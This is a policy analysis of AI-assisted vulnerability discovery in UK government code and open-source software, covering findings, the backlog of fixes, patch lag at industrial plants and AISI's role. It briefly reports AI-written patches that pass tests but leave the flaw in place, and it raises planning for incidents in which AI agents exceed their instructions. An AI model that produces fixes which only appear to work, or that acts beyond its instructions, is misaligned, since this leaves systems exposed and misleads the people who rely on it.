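This trial appears to have been the first part of Project Dromos, two pilots run by the Government Cyber Unit. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October that the pilots had used AI "to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities" in 18 departments (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The pilots covered 548 code repositories. The 1,352 vulnerabilities probably include the earlier 407 findings, because the Cabinet Office linked to the June account when it described the pilots.

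| | AISI's own platform | First government trial | Both government pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they searched | A copy of AISI's cloud platform | Public code from nine organisations | 548 repositories in 18 departments |
| Findings | Several, including a five-step route to other users' data | 407 | 1,352 |
| Cost of using the models | Under £1,000 | £13,000 | – |

The larger number is difficult to interpret because the government has not broken it down by severity or department (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) treated the flaws as a serious concern, whereas ministers presented finding them as a success. Either reading could be right, since ten flaws that let an outsider into a benefits system would matter more than 1,352 minor mistakes.

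It is also unclear what "address" means. Chapman reports, more specifically, that departments had fixed all the critical flaws. For the rest, "address" could mean that departments repaired the flaw, or that they left it in place and either added a safeguard elsewhere or decided that nothing needed doing. All three can be sensible.

The search also did not find everything. In November an outside researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in UK government code (Lojo, 2026, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*). They may have been in code that the pilots had not examined. The government is now spending another £24 million to extend the programme, about 1,800 times what the first trial spent on tokens. This suggests that it expects much wider searches, a lot of human work, or both.

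Searching code can reveal mistakes in software a department wrote, but not a stolen password or an overdue update to a product it bought, so it would not have prevented every attack the government faced that autumn. After the attack on the DWP, the prime minister ordered a review of the government's cyber defences.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Optimists argue that AI favours defenders because defenders can search their own private code, use the best models before criminals get them, and remove a flaw for every user with one update. Two findings support this view. RUSI, a British defence think tank, noted that Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly helped to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and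 over 85% in 2026.

But finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it. A person has to check that the flaw is real and tell the program's maintainers, who then have to write, test and release a fix that every user has to install. AI has made finding flaws much faster than these later steps.

The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use Mythos to search for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and records the results in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger in early November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that only 217 were labelled "fixed" and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic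 added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger.

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all the findings but 4% of those that maintainers knew about. The second figure is fairer to maintainers, who can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The main delay comes before flaws are reported. In October Anthropic said its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

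The ledger also leaves out many repairs. Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. Since maintainers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, the true number of repairs is probably well above 217. Even so, it would have to be many times higher to keep up with the number of flaws found.

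In the same two months, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that findings wait so long that other people discover them first. If researchers can find the same flaws independently, criminals with similar models probably can too. Since a duplicate is still a real flaw, the duplicates are better evidence of danger than of poor work by Anthropic.

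Maintainers also have to deal with incorrect reports. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, and VulnCheck reports that this shifts much of the checking to the projects. The maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejected 19 as not being security flaws, and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94% of the findings it has checked are real. Programmers have searched curl for flaws for decades, so the results there may be unusually poor, but a volunteer who rejects three reports for every one accepted has less time for repairs.

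AI could also write the fixes, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws under many different conditions. The models rarely blocked every way to trigger a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose difficult cases and both models now have stronger successors, so the failure rate for ordinary flaws today may be much lower. Such failures are still worrying in industry, where a small change in a program's behaviour could disrupt a physical process.

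The new American clearinghouse may help to put this backlog in order, but it doesn't supply more people to write fixes.

### Why plants gain less than offices

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and an AI model can compare the old and new versions to work out how to exploit it. This puts anyone who can't install the fix quickly at a disadvantage. Suppose an office installs updates within 14 days, a plant has to wait 180 days for its next maintenance stop, and AI cuts the time attackers need to turn a fix into a working attack from 30 days to two. The office, which used to update before an attack was ready, could now be exposed for up to 12 days, and the plant's exposure would grow from 150 days to 178.

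| | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office (fix after 14 days) | 0 | 12 |
| Plant (fix after 180 days) | 150 | 178 |

In this illustration, faster attacks increase the office's risk more, because the plant was already exposed for months. The plant's greater problem is the number of fixes. If AI helps researchers find five times as many flaws in the plant's software, five times as many published weaknesses will stay unpatched until its next shutdown. Finding these flaws makes the software safer in the long run, but it can make a plant that is slow to install fixes less safe in the meantime.

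Updates can't protect controllers that are designed to execute any command they receive. For plants that use them, finding flaws faster helps mainly with the remote-access products and firewalls that keep intruders away from the controllers. Operators can usually update these products without shutting down equipment.

Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks, however. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%, or between five and 160 of every 10,000 similar flaws. Some flaws may also be too recent for attackers to have used them yet. A utility could manage that number if it knew which flaws to worry about, so choosing them well would help it more than a longer list.

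Good basic security would also have stopped most of the attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* similarly calls effective security controls "the best line of defence" as new flaws appear, and recommends ways to detect and contain intruders. Such measures work even against undiscovered flaws, and a plant can adopt many of them without stopping its equipment.

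In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, have gone further by jointly telling firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can act as fast as AI-driven attacks. Banks are better placed to do this than water companies because they have larger security teams and a wrongly blocked payment is easier to reverse than a stopped pump.

On this evidence, AI favours defenders who control their own software, can check findings and can install fixes quickly. A browser maker or a large government department can meet those conditions, but a small utility with old equipment and one security engineer usually can't. For now, the utility probably faces faster attackers without gaining much from faster searches for flaws. This could change if suppliers repair their products before attackers find the flaws, but the utility would still have to install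 the repairs.

### What an AI institute adds

Cyber agencies do most of the practical resilience work. They warn operators, investigate intrusions and have long experience of persuading organisations to install updates. When AISI published the results of its cloud search, it sensibly referred defenders to the NCSC's questions on using AI to find flaws.

AISI's main contribution is knowing how to get good work out of models and how far to trust the results. Its finding that many models perform similarly at searching code held up in the government trial, provided that people designed the process well. This finding bears on RUSI's question of how Britain can reduce its strategic dependence in cyber defence. American export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models in the same month that the first trial's results appeared. If slightly weaker models can do much of the searching, losing access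 to a stronger one would do less damage to Britain's defences. Weaker models are less likely to be enough for the hardest work, such as finding AISI's own five-step route, where AISI credited a model with strong hacking skills.

An institute that tests unreleased models can also warn defenders about abilities attackers may soon have, whereas a cyber agency learns most from attacks that have already happened. The warning is useful only if operators can act on it in time. Open-weight models lag the most capable models in hacking by four to seven months, and a plant with 180 days between maintenance stops could spend most of that time waiting for the next one.

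AISI also knows how AI agents misbehave, partly from its own failed test in July. In October the government said that AISI and the NCSC were helping to plan its response to serious incidents caused by AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A cyber agency normally looks for an intruder and cuts off access. If a company's own agent causes the incident by exceeding its instructions, there may be no intruder, and responders will need to know what the agent was trying to do and whether other agents are involved.

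Ministers are also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, should help essential services to identify and report near misses involving AI. AISI has awarded a grant to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to study how to investigate such incidents and learn from them. Near misses are especially informative where failures are rare. If a control-room operator rejects a dangerous recommendation, no harm results, and there is nothing to report under rules that cover only accidents. Records of how often AI makes dangerous recommendations, and how often staff notice them, would provide real figures to replace the two invented ones in the control-room example.
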